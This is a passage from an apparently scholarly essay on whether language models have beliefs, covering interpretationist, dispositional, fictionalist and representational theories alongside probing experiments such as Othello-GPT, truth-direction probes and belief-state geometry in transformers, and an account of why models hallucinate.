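*Interpretationism* turns this method of prediction into a theory of what belief is. As Lederman and Mahowald state it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. To do this, the hypothesis must make predictions that are accurate enough, cover many situations that we can specify independently (which they call power), and are easy to derive (tractability). Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is tractable but has no power, since we can't tell when the apple has this desire except by watching it fall. Strength on one count can make up for weakness on another. For example, atomic physics might in principle predict better than psychology whether a friend will want coffee, but nobody could do the calculation.

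*Dispositionalism*, a closely related view, identifies beliefs with tendencies to act and react in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if P and your other beliefs were true. If Ruth believes the bridge is closed and wants to get to work, she will be disposed to take the long way. With the same belief, she would be disposed to head for the bridge if she wanted an excuse to be late. An interpreter therefore can't identify a belief from a single action, and has to ascribe beliefs and desires together.

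Interpretationism doesn't require a believer to have any particular internal mechanism. People correctly ascribed beliefs to each other for thousands of years while holding false theories of the brain, and beings from another planet might have beliefs without anything like neurons. A believer needn't be conscious or clever either. Lederman and Mahowald point out that on many views, including this one, fish and spiders have beliefs.

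A believer also doesn't need to be able to check anything. Dennett's method assumes that a system believes what its evidence supports, so it will work badly on a system that never responds to evidence. But Sheryl, whose lesion stops her revising her view that the farmers' market is on Fridays, still counts as believing it, because we can use that belief to predict where she will be every Friday.

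Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, describes a bold version of this view, on which a subject believes exactly what an *ideal* interpreter would judge that it believes. Real interpreters make mistakes, so a subject may not have the beliefs that an observer attributes to it. Someone who chats with ELIZA for an hour may be sure that it has opinions, but Lederman and Mahowald say that treating it as a table of stock replies predicts its output better, including its blunders.

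Interpretationists think language models are different. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to describe Lu. It might say that Lu teaches, does research and reads French. We can immediately predict most of this by supposing that the model believes what we told it. The training text and the network's weights also explain the answer, but no one could use them to predict the next one. Ascribing beliefs can help even when a model makes things up. If it says, with no evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's answers on every subject were wildly inconsistent, interpretationists would conclude that it believed nothing.

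Frankish tested whether ascribing beliefs to ChatGPT 3.5 helps predict its behaviour by asking it where the novelist Balzac got married. It said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan called Sally who wanted to see where her favourite author married should go there. Frankish thinks no one could have predicted these replies without ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. But on another trial the model said Paris. A few such lapses are compatible with belief, since people misremember things too, but ascribing the belief stops being useful if they are common. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that ascribing beliefs predicts the behaviour of highly capable models well, though not always that of early ones.

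The case for ascribing beliefs to a bare predictor is weaker. When it gives "closed" a probability of 0.6 and "open" 0.3, neither the belief that the bridge is closed nor the belief that it is open predicts those numbers. The network will continue a novel in which the bridge is open as readily as a news report in which it is closed. Frankish points out that if we instead said it wants to predict the next word and has beliefs about words, we would have to ascribe such detailed beliefs about word sequences that we might as well take the design stance. Ascribing ordinary beliefs starts to help when a conversation loop or a carefully written prompt restricts the network to answering questions.

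Beliefs predict behaviour only in combination with desires, and Frankish thinks a chatbot has only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The aim of the game is to produce replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this view, a chatbot doesn't want to inform or warn anyone, because doing so would meet no need of its own. Chatbots are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", with plenty of beliefs and hardly any desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) also takes an interpretationist approach to a chatbot's desires.

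The argument from needs fits poorly with the rest of Frankish's approach. Suppose an assistant checks the council's closures without being asked and reroutes a user's delivery. Ascribing to it a desire to get the delivery there predicts this behaviour better than ascribing a desire to chat. An interpretationist would then have good reason to ascribe the richer desire, whether or not the assistant needs anything.

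### From answering questions to having beliefs

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) reach a stronger conclusion without relying on any theory of belief. They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when we ask it for the capital of France. They then add a network of conditionals. If we can rely on a system to answer many questions about a subject correctly, it must know something about that subject, and whatever it knows, it also believes. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent "on par with humans".

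They claim only that answering a question is strong evidence of a belief, not that having the belief is part of what answering consists in. We find out what other people think in much the same way, without examining their brains. In their view, mistakes do little to weaken this evidence, because small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that children have minds.

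The argument depends on what counts as observing an answer. We can observe that ChatGPT produces the right text in reply to a question, but Williams's machine did that too, and he denied that it had beliefs. If answering means telling someone what you take to be true, then it implies belief, but reading the text doesn't establish that ChatGPT has answered in this sense. Cappelen and Dever expect to be accused of begging the question, and ask why language models should be harder to interpret than people, whose inner workings are also obscure. One reason is that we have a lot of other evidence about people, such as which way Ruth drives after she says the bridge is closed.

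Other philosophers reject different steps of the argument. Frankish grants ChatGPT millions of beliefs but denies that it asserts or advises anything, so on his view it has the beliefs without really answering. Williams rejected the step from knowledge to belief. Even if the observation and the two conditionals each had a 90% chance of being right, and the chances were independent, there would be only about a 73% chance that all three were right. Cappelen and Dever would reject the assumption of independence, since they think that the parts of a mind support one another. But that won't persuade a critic who doubts that ChatGPT has any of those parts.

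### Quasi-belief

Some disputes about what a model will do get stuck on whether it has real beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to avoid this question by arguing that language models have *quasi-beliefs*. A system has a quasi-belief that the bridge is closed if interpreting it as believing this makes sense of what it does and helps to predict what it will do next.

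Chalmers's test for quasi-belief is the interpretationist's test for belief. The only difference is that Chalmers is defining a new word, whereas an interpretationist says that passing the test is what belief *is*. Something can have both a quasi-belief and a real belief, as Ruth does, and a quasi-belief isn't a faint or partial belief. We can ask whether a navigation assistant quasi-believes that the bridge is closed, and so predict its route, without first settling whether it really believes this. Chalmers also asks which entity has the quasi-beliefs.

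Chalmers replies to the objection that models are too inconsistent to have even quasi-beliefs. He says a core of consistency is enough, and that a model can lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where its answers are erratic. That seems right, but it means we have to establish quasi-beliefs subject by subject.

### Whether this makes belief too cheap

Many people will think that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs must be wrong. An interpretationist could reply that taking the intentional stance towards a thermostat explains nothing extra, because "It turns the heating on below 19 degrees" already predicts everything it does. Dennett was more willing to count such systems as believers, because he thought any line between real believers and things that are merely convenient to treat as believers would be arbitrary. Accepting that the thermostat has a belief is also less implausible than it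 seems, since believing that the something is too something is very different from believing that a bridge is closed.

DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that psychological explanations can fit a machine's behaviour without being true, and that this problem isn't limited to thermostats. For example, we could say that a robot vacuum cleaner moves as it does because it wants to survey the flat for dust, or that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess. Words like "believe" and "know" normally describe states of living creatures with brains, and using them for machines implies a psychology that the machines may not have. DeVita thinks explanations that use quasi-beliefs avoid this implication only by being hollow, and might miss rich inner states of a kind that psychology has never studied.

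We can predict most of what the vacuum cleaner does from its design, as we can with the thermostat. Deep Blue is a better example, because the intentional stance does help there. But saying that Deep Blue is really "crunching" data doesn't rule out its having beliefs about the game, just as describing Ruth's neurons doesn't rule out her having them. Calling quasi-beliefs hollow also expects too much of them. We ascribe them to predict behaviour, and doing so doesn't stop anyone from looking for richer inner states.

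DeVita proposes replacing this vocabulary with diagrams of information flow. In the diagram for knowledge, a query draws on an information base and produces a matching output. The diagram for belief adds a number between 0 and 1 for certainty. These diagrams avoid implying that a machine has human psychology, but a library catalogue fits the diagram for knowledge, so we would still want to know which of the systems that fit the diagrams have beliefs.

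Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* contains a more serious counterexample. Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have already listed every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever the user types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. It can discuss the bridge as sensibly as Ruth can, but Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all it does is look things up.

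The obvious reply is that nobody could build it. Suppose that the user makes 30 remarks in the hour and has only 1,000 sensible options each time. The list must then cover

1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰

different conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This shows that the behaviour of real systems is good *evidence* that they are doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations. A language model with a trillion weights can't be Block's machine. But interpretationism is a theory of what belief is, so it should give the right answer about machines that are merely possible.

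An interpretationist could instead say that the machine lacks power because its list contains no replies for after the hour is up, but Block could make the list longer. Tractability doesn't help either. The list predicts the machine's replies perfectly, but nobody talking to the machine could use it, while the hypothesis that the machine believes the bridge is closed would let them predict its replies well. So the interpretationist has to accept that the machine has beliefs or add a condition, for example that the replies must not come from a list that someone else wrote out in advance. The condition is reasonable, but adding it means admitting that what goes on inside a system can matter to whether it has beliefs.

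### Ascribing beliefs as make-believe

Perhaps ascriptions of belief to chatbots are useful but not true. This view is a form of *fictionalism*. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends a similar view about the meaning of chatbots' outputs, and it is close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view. According to Mallory, users make believe that the outputs mean something, as children make believe that the floor is lava. Some games of make-believe help us learn about the world. For example, if someone tells us that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is.

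Fictionalism needn't treat users as confused. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his program ELIZA for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. This startled Weizenbaum, who called such reactions delusional thinking. Mallory thinks the secretary could have been imagining that the program was a person without believing it.

We can also treat talk of belief as pretence. A driver who says "the app thinks the bridge is closed" may only be pretending that the app has opinions, and still tell her passenger something true about which route it will suggest. This view fits the way people talk about thermostats and cars that won't start. But the facts constrain this pretence tightly. Unlike children who decide that the sofa is lava too, the driver can't decide that the app thinks the bridge is open and still predict its routes. Calling Italy a boot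 shows that a description can fit the facts and still be a fiction, but in that case we know what a boot is and that Italy isn't one. A fictionalist about belief has to say what real believers have that the chatbot lacks, and that missing feature, rather than the pretence, would then be the reason to deny that it has beliefs.

### The map by which we steer

Many philosophers think the missing feature would be a certain kind of inner state. In 1929 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote that a belief of the primary sort is "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". A map can be wrong, because its layout is supposed to match the place, and it counts as a belief only if we steer by it. Ruth has something like a map on which the crossing is blocked, and she can use it to get to work, give a lorry driver directions or plan a walk. Block's machine has only a list of things to say about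 the town.

Deep theories hold that a belief is a real inner state of the believer. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a simple rule for identifying such states in a language model. We make separate lists of the characteristic functions of beliefs, desires and intentions. If an inner state performs the functions on exactly one list, we classify it as that kind of state. The paper expresses doubt that we can apply this rule successfully with current methods of looking inside networks.

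In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether language models have inner representations of the world and whether those representations guide action. They take conditions from existing theories of representation and check whether models meet them, whereas Cappelen and Dever started from observations. The conditions are that inner states carry information about the world, affect the output, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a selective process such as training. They conclude that the states of language models meet all five, drawing partly on experiments in which researchers read a game board from a network's activity.

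Goldstein and Levinstein consider it well supported that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. A chatbot meets this requirement only if its outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals it is pursuing. Goldstein and Levinstein find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. An agent that carries out long plans would provide better evidence about belief than a chatbot that only replies.

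### Four conditions on an inner state

Herrmann and Levinstein set out the conditions an inner state must meet for it to be useful to call it a belief. They don't claim that every believer must have such a state. They look at inner states because the usual ways of eliciting a person's beliefs don't work well on a language model.

One of these is to pay people for accurate forecasts. Suppose Ruth reports a credence of x that the bridge is closed, and we pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is and 1 − x² dollars if it isn't. If her real credence is q, she can expect

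q[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − q)[1 − x²]

dollars. The slope of this expression with respect to x is 2(q − x), so it is highest when x = q. With a real credence of 0.75, she can expect about 81 cents if she reports 0.75, but only 75 cents if she claims to be certain. Honesty pays, as long as she wants the money. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and alter its internal activity far more easily than they can a person's. They often read it with a *probe*, a simple classifier that they train to pick out a feature, such as whether a statement is true.

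Herrmann and Levinstein's first of four conditions is *accuracy*, which means the state should be mostly right about things we would expect the system to have true beliefs about. Suppose a network reads clear council notices about a hundred bridges, and a candidate state marks only 50 of them correctly. If the network answers questions about the bridges well, that state can't be the reason. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a system trained on false information might have reasonable beliefs that were mostly wrong. They still ask for accuracy because it is easier to test than reasonableness and explains success better.

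*Coherence* requires the state to treat related sentences consistently. A state that gives "The bridge is closed" a credence of 0.9 and "The bridge is not closed" a credence of 0.7 fails, since the two should add up to 1. So does one whose credence changes when "shut" replaces "closed". The state should also assign credences to combinations, such as "The bridge is closed and the ferry is running", and these shouldn't be higher than the credence of either half. Coherence by itself proves little, because a state that tracked what is true in a certain novel, or what most people believe, could also be coherent.

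Herrmann and Levinstein's *uniformity* requirement is that the system should represent truth in the same way on different subjects. A system would fail it if one pattern of activity marked true statements about road bridges, an unrelated pattern marked true statements about railway bridges, and no rule existed for finding the pattern for footbridges. Each pattern might be accurate and coherent, but a probe trained to detect the first would be no use for detecting the others. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this requirement is pragmatic. With better methods, researchers might find a rule connecting patterns that now look unrelated.

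The last condition is *use*. A state could accurately and coherently mark the bridge as closed without influencing anything the system says or does, like the closure order in the council's filing cabinet. An experimenter can test for use by changing the state from "closed" to "open" and checking whether the system's answers and routes change to match. But an honest assistant and one trying to mislead drivers would both use the state, only to say opposite things. We therefore need some idea of what a system is trying to do before we can tell whether it is using a state as a belief, much as an interpretationist has to ascribe beliefs and desires together.

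### Right behaviour without a single inner state

The two approaches can disagree about the same system. Suppose a navigation assistant says a bridge is closed, sends lorries round it and allows extra time for deliveries. Engineers look inside and find no single state that marks the bridge as closed. One mechanism answers questions, another plans routes and a third estimates times, and each separately extracted the closure from the council's notice. An interpretationist would say that the assistant believes the bridge is closed, because attributing this belief to it predicts everything it does. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss the possibility of a model that tracks the truth in this piecemeal way. They allow that it would have beliefs in some sense, but not that it would have a single belief-like representation.

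The lack of a single state might be visible in the assistant's behaviour. When the bridge reopens on Friday, perhaps only the question-answering mechanism is updated. The assistant would then say that the bridge is open while still sending lorries the long way round. An interpretationist can count this against ascribing the belief, because no single belief about the bridge predicts both behaviours. But if the three mechanisms always changed together, whatever the evidence, it would be hard to say why the assistant needed a single state to have a belief.

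It isn't clear that people always have a single inner state that guides both what they say and what they do. The neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner studied a patient, known as D.F., who couldn't report the angle of a slot but turned a card to the correct angle when she posted it through. Her brain evidently used one source of information to guide her hand and another to guide what she said. In most people the two agree, so people don't notice that they are separate.

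## Whether predicting text requires tracking the world

Several views of belief require an inner state that tracks what the belief is about. In a simple case, we can prove that a perfect sequence predictor needs such a state and work out exactly what it is. This result bears on whether training on text could produce a state that tracks a bridge, for example, which may seem impossible because a bare sequence predictor never sees one.

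### A bridge behind the reports

Suppose a network's only information about a town is a daily traffic report of one word, either "queue" or "clear". The town's bridge never appears in the report, but the word is "queue" with probability 0.8 when the bridge is closed and 0.2 when it is open. Each night, the bridge switches between open and closed with probability 0.1.

Let b be the credence that the bridge is closed, given the reports so far. There are two ways to get the word "queue". The bridge may be closed and produce a queue, which has probability 0.8b, or it may be open and produce one anyway, which has probability 0.2(1 − b). Together these give

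P(queue) = 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.6b

Once the report reads "queue", the new credence is the share of this total that comes from a closed bridge:

b after "queue" = 0.8b / (0.2 + 0.6b)

This is Bayes' rule. Starting from 0.5, one "queue" gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The bridge may then change overnight, so the credence for the next day is

b next day = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b

which is 0.74. The probability of another "queue" is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.644. If the second word is "queue", the credence rises to about 0.92. If it is "clear", the credence falls to about 0.42.

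The order of the reports matters too. "Queue" followed by "clear" gives 0.42, but "clear" followed by "queue" gives 0.58, because yesterday's report is weaker evidence about today than today's is. A network that only counted queues would make the same prediction in both cases, but the right probabilities of "queue" on the third day are 0.46 and 0.54.

Training pushes a network towards these numbers because it penalises surprisal. If the real probability of "queue" is q and the network gives it p, the average surprisal is

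−q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. The best possible predictor therefore outputs 0.2 + 0.6b every day, and anyone can recover b from that output by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6. Two histories that lead to different credences need different predictions, so the network has to keep them apart. It could in principle store a separate answer for every history, like Block's conversation machine. But 30 days of reports have more than a billion possible histories, and the two short rules above cover all of them.

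Real networks are not perfect predictors, so the proof describes what training rewards, not what any particular network contains. It still shows that facts about other things can be useful to a system trained only to predict words. The predictor in the proof has to respond to evidence about the bridge, and its state changes when the evidence does.

### The same numbers without a bridge

A second town has no bridge, but it has a festival that is either on or off. The festival keeps its state each night with probability 0.9. The report reads "queue" with probability 0.8 when the festival is on and 0.2 when it is off. The reports from the two towns therefore have the same statistics. If the towns happened to produce the same training text, two networks that started with the same weights and went through the same training would end up identical. After one "queue", each would carry the number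 0.74 into the next day. That number is the probability that the bridge is closed in the first town and that the festival is on in the second.

Prediction also doesn't determine how finely the state divides the world. The council might close the bridge because of a crack or because of a flood. If both closures produce the same reports, distinguishing them would not improve a system's predictions. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences, and they expect a network to track the smallest one.

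Richer text would soon distinguish the towns, since people write about barriers in one and brass bands in the other. This was McCarthy's point about long messages. But no amount of text would help in Putnam's Twin Earth case. Theories that tie content to causes and history can explain why the two networks differ in content, because a bridge shaped the first network's training text and a festival shaped the second's. A theory based only on relations among inner states would assign both networks the same content. The example of the two towns therefore supports externalism, though it also shows that prediction can require a state that tracks something outside the text.

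### Hidden states in trained networks

Shai and colleagues tested whether real networks learn states like b, using small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In this research, "belief state" is a technical term for the probabilities an ideal observer would give to the hidden states of a process after seeing its output so far. These probabilities are also called the *posterior*, a less misleading word here.

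In their main experiment, the researchers trained a transformer to predict the next letter in sequences of A, B and C produced by a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's posterior assigns a probability to each hidden state. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each posterior corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the points the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final inner state to the posterior, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. The pattern also appeared when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled which posterior went with which sequence, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the map alone could not have produced the pattern.

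In the bridge example, the credence and the prediction carry the same information, so finding the credence inside a network would add little to knowing that it predicts well. A further experiment avoided this problem with a process that produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Once an observer knows where a group of three begins, the first bit doesn't help predict the second but is needed to predict the third. The network therefore has to keep information that doesn't affect its next prediction. Distances between its inner states closely matched distances between the posteriors, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95. For distances between next-bit predictions, R² was only 0.31.

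These experiments found posteriors in the network but did not show how the network calculates them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined *attention*, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention handles all the earlier tokens at once, so it can't apply Bayes' rule to one report after another. They found that attention instead starts from the long-run average and adds a separate correction for each token, with smaller corrections for older ones. In the bridge example, today's "queue" would add 0.3 to the average of 0.5, and yesterday's would add 0.24. The total would be 1.04, which is too high for any probability, and the exact answer is 0.92. In the networks they studied, the next stage of processing brought the states close to the exact posteriors.

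Memorising sequences can't explain all such results. In one task from *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), each sequence used a new random matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. After five pairs, the best prediction for a new input gives each of the 15 remaining outputs a probability of 1/15. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, and the network trained on only 100,000 sequences. On new inputs, the network's probability for any set of outputs was on average within 0.027 of the exact value.

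Tracking many things at once could quickly become unmanageable. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on five hidden processes running together. Tracking every combination would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The networks used about 10. Early in training, they tended towards separate tracking even when the processes depended on one another, although this separate tracking made their predictions worse. Such a network might track a bridge and a ferry but be slow to learn that the ferry runs only when the bridge is closed.

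Natural language is a harder test because nobody knows all the hidden variables behind it, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its internal states in one of eight directions, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. A small network trained on this text learned to represent the hidden variable, and a linear map from its states matched the exact posterior with an R² of 0.49. But a control network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random reached 0.41. Most of the score seems to have come from recognising the kind of text each direction produced, and much less from learning how the variable moved.

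Full-size language models also track some hidden quantities. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 a thousand numbers scattered around 300, then switched to numbers scattered around 700. The model's predictions moved quickly to the new average but became more spread out, as if either average were still possible, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Its inner states followed a curved path. When the researchers moved a state along this curve, the predicted average changed and the spread stayed roughly right, so the model's output depended on these states. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that inner states in large models shift smoothly with evidence and track the uncertainty given by an exact calculation.

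What such states track in ordinary prose is much less clear. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might encode a posterior. Five of 13 candidates passed the main test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. The candidates mostly seemed to concern grammar and style, such as whether a passage is in the first or third person. This fits Butlin's suspicion that text prediction gives states the function of tracking text. A hidden variable that helps to predict prose may be a fact about the sentence itself rather than about something it describes, such as a bridge.

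### Othello-GPT

The best-known early evidence that sequence predictors model a world came from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on the move lists of 20 million random games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When they removed from the training data every game that opened with a particular one of the four possible first moves, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

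They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this internal record of the board, the researchers edited the activity so that the probe read one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's next predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. The input moves had not changed, so the predictions must have depended on the internal record, much as Ramsey's believer steers by a map.

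Simple linear probes at first got more than 20% of squares wrong because they labelled discs as black or white. Later researchers read the board with over 99% accuracy by labelling discs as "mine" or "yours" instead, as Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven language models also learned the board layout when trained on Othello.

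But the network seems to build its board from a large collection of local rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. Singh and colleagues found that short rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. Switching off the neurons for a particular pattern harmed the network's predictions of a move more when that pattern made the move legal than when another pattern did.

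Local rules can still produce a map, just as human vision builds a scene from responses to small patches of light. A more serious problem is that in some networks the rules give different results for the same board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite earlier work on an Othello model trained on championship games, which accepted a next move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. They also found that the version trained on random games put up to 7.1% of its probability on illegal moves late in the game. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined how Othello models extrapolate from a little new information. The models relied more on which next moves were legal than on the full board, even though two boards with the same legal next moves can allow different moves later.

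Othello-GPT refutes the claim that sequence prediction can never produce an inner model that guides a network's output. It gives stronger support to views that require an inner map than to the claim that the map will be complete. Unlike a report about a bridge, a list of Othello moves can't be out of date or mistaken, because it completely determines where the discs are. A network that models what a bridge report describes may still have no state that distinguishes true reports from false ones.

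### The search for an inner marker of truth

Researchers have looked for such a state directly. They give a language model many short sentences, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and train a probe to tell the true sentences from the false ones using only the model's internal activity. Early probes did well on new sentences of the same kind, but failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not in France". A probe trained only on plain sentences might detect that Paris and France are associated, which is a good guide to truth in plain sentences but not in negated ones.

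Whether a probe fails on negated statements depends partly on which layer of the model it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures this with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on simple statements without negation scored almost perfectly on those statements but about 0 on their negations, which means it nearly always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same simple statements also worked well on negated ones.

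A simple model from Bürger and colleagues, which *Social Priors* (2026) uses, explains how a probe can be so consistently wrong. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. The model says that a sentence shifts the network's inner state by

t·g + t·p·h

where g is a direction for truth and h is a direction whose meaning reverses with negation. In plain sentences p is always +1, so the probe learns to measure the combination g + h. If g and h are at right angles, with lengths G and H, the probe gives a true plain sentence a score of G² + H² and a true negated sentence a score of G² − H². With G = 1 and H = 2, these scores are 5 and −3. Training on both kinds of sentence allows researchers to separate g from h.

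This method has worked well. *Social Priors* reports that a truth direction found in the model Qwen3-32B perfectly separated true from false among both plain and negated statements. The same direction worked in 15 fine-tuned models, with a median AUROC of 0.96 on new statements. But a classifier with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes. When the threshold was set to accept only 1% of false statements, the direction typically recognised just half of the true ones.

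*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the probes in earlier experiments by Marks and Tegmark only pick up patterns in the wording, by training a simple classifier on the words alone. When trained on plain and negated sentences about cities and tested on negated sentences about Spanish translations, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance. The published probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of Llama-2. But probes trained on sentences saying that one number is larger than another scored only 0.07 and 0.55 on sentences saying that one is smaller.

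On simple statements, the best markers do well on accuracy and pass the most basic test of coherence, negation. The trouble with "larger" and "smaller" counts against uniformity. Reading a marker doesn't show that the model uses it; that takes edits like those in the Othello experiments. The marker also may not track truth. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also widely accepted and likely to appear in an encyclopedia. A marker that tracked either of those properties instead would pass most of the same tests. To tell which property a marker tracks, researchers need statements that have one property but not another, such as popular myths, which are widely accepted but false.

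*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that probes mostly do not find correct answers inside models that give wrong ones, though some researchers had hoped they would. If so, many false answers reflect missing information rather than a model having the right answer and giving a different one.

*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues instead that models make up false answers because they represent tokens but not propositions, so nothing inside them can be true or false. The probe results count against the general version of this claim, since a state that separates true statements from false ones across topics and negations is at least a start on representing propositions. The paper's separate objection, that training text is an unreliable source of truth, is harder to answer.

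### Matching text without getting the facts right

The bridge predictor needed a credence about the bridge because the reports depended on the bridge. More generally, if the report reads "queue" with probability c when the bridge is closed and a when it is open, then

P(queue) = a + (c − a)b

Suppose a lazy reporter writes "queue" on eight days out of ten, regardless of the traffic. Then c and a are both 0.8, the last term disappears, and a perfect predictor can ignore the bridge. Text can also depend on the world in a misleading way. *Language Without Propositions* cites evidence that the myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears in print much more often than the correct statement. A network that matched this text perfectly would repeat the myth more often than the truth, even if it had an internal state that marked the myth as false.

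A language model trained on error-free text still produces false statements. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn a rule for adding numbers, but no rule gives a stranger's date of birth. Their argument uses the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text.

Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, all true. Famous people's birthdays appear many times, but 2,000 of the statements are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in nearly the same position, so about 20% of the time it will concern someone whose birthday wasn't in the training text. If the network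 always answers with a date, it will get about one in 365 of these right, so its overall error rate on such questions will be at least about 19.9%.

The network could make these errors while predicting perfectly. After "Her birthday is", people nearly always write a date, so if the network has no information about the person, its best possible prediction gives each date a probability of about 1/365. But the sampling procedure has to pick one, and the output might be "Her birthday is 14 March". This is almost certainly false, but it looks just like a statement of something the network has learned. The network then predicts later words from text that includes the invented date.

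This supports Hofweber and colleagues' argument that the states of a pure text predictor should be judged against the text and not the facts. The false birthday is not a failure by the standard of prediction. But it would also be wrong to say the network believed the birthday was 14 March. An interpretationist would run the network again, get a different date, and conclude that it had no belief about the birthday.

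A system can avoid the error by saying that it doesn't know, which post-training could encourage. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests do the opposite, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with any chance of being right then has a better expected score than no answer. They suggest deducting points for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs three points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

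p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points on average, so it pays to answer only when p is above 0.75.

We can measure how often a model guesses by taking the questions it didn't answer correctly and finding the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. Imagine two models that each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. With a guessing rate of 60%, the first would get 24 of the other 40 wrong and decline 16. With a rate of 5%, the second would get two wrong and decline 38. The rate means little without the number of correct answers, since a model that declined every question would never guess. But to answer 60 correctly and decline nearly all the others, the second model must respond to some difference between the questions it can answer and those it can't. If post-training produced a model like the second, that would support the view of Hofweber and colleagues and of Coelho Mollo and Millière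 that post-training can make accuracy part of what a network's states are for. It would give much less support to the idea that text prediction alone has the same effect, because a model trained only to predict text is rewarded for writing "I don't know" only as often as people do.

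## Whether a model's answers hang together and change with evidence

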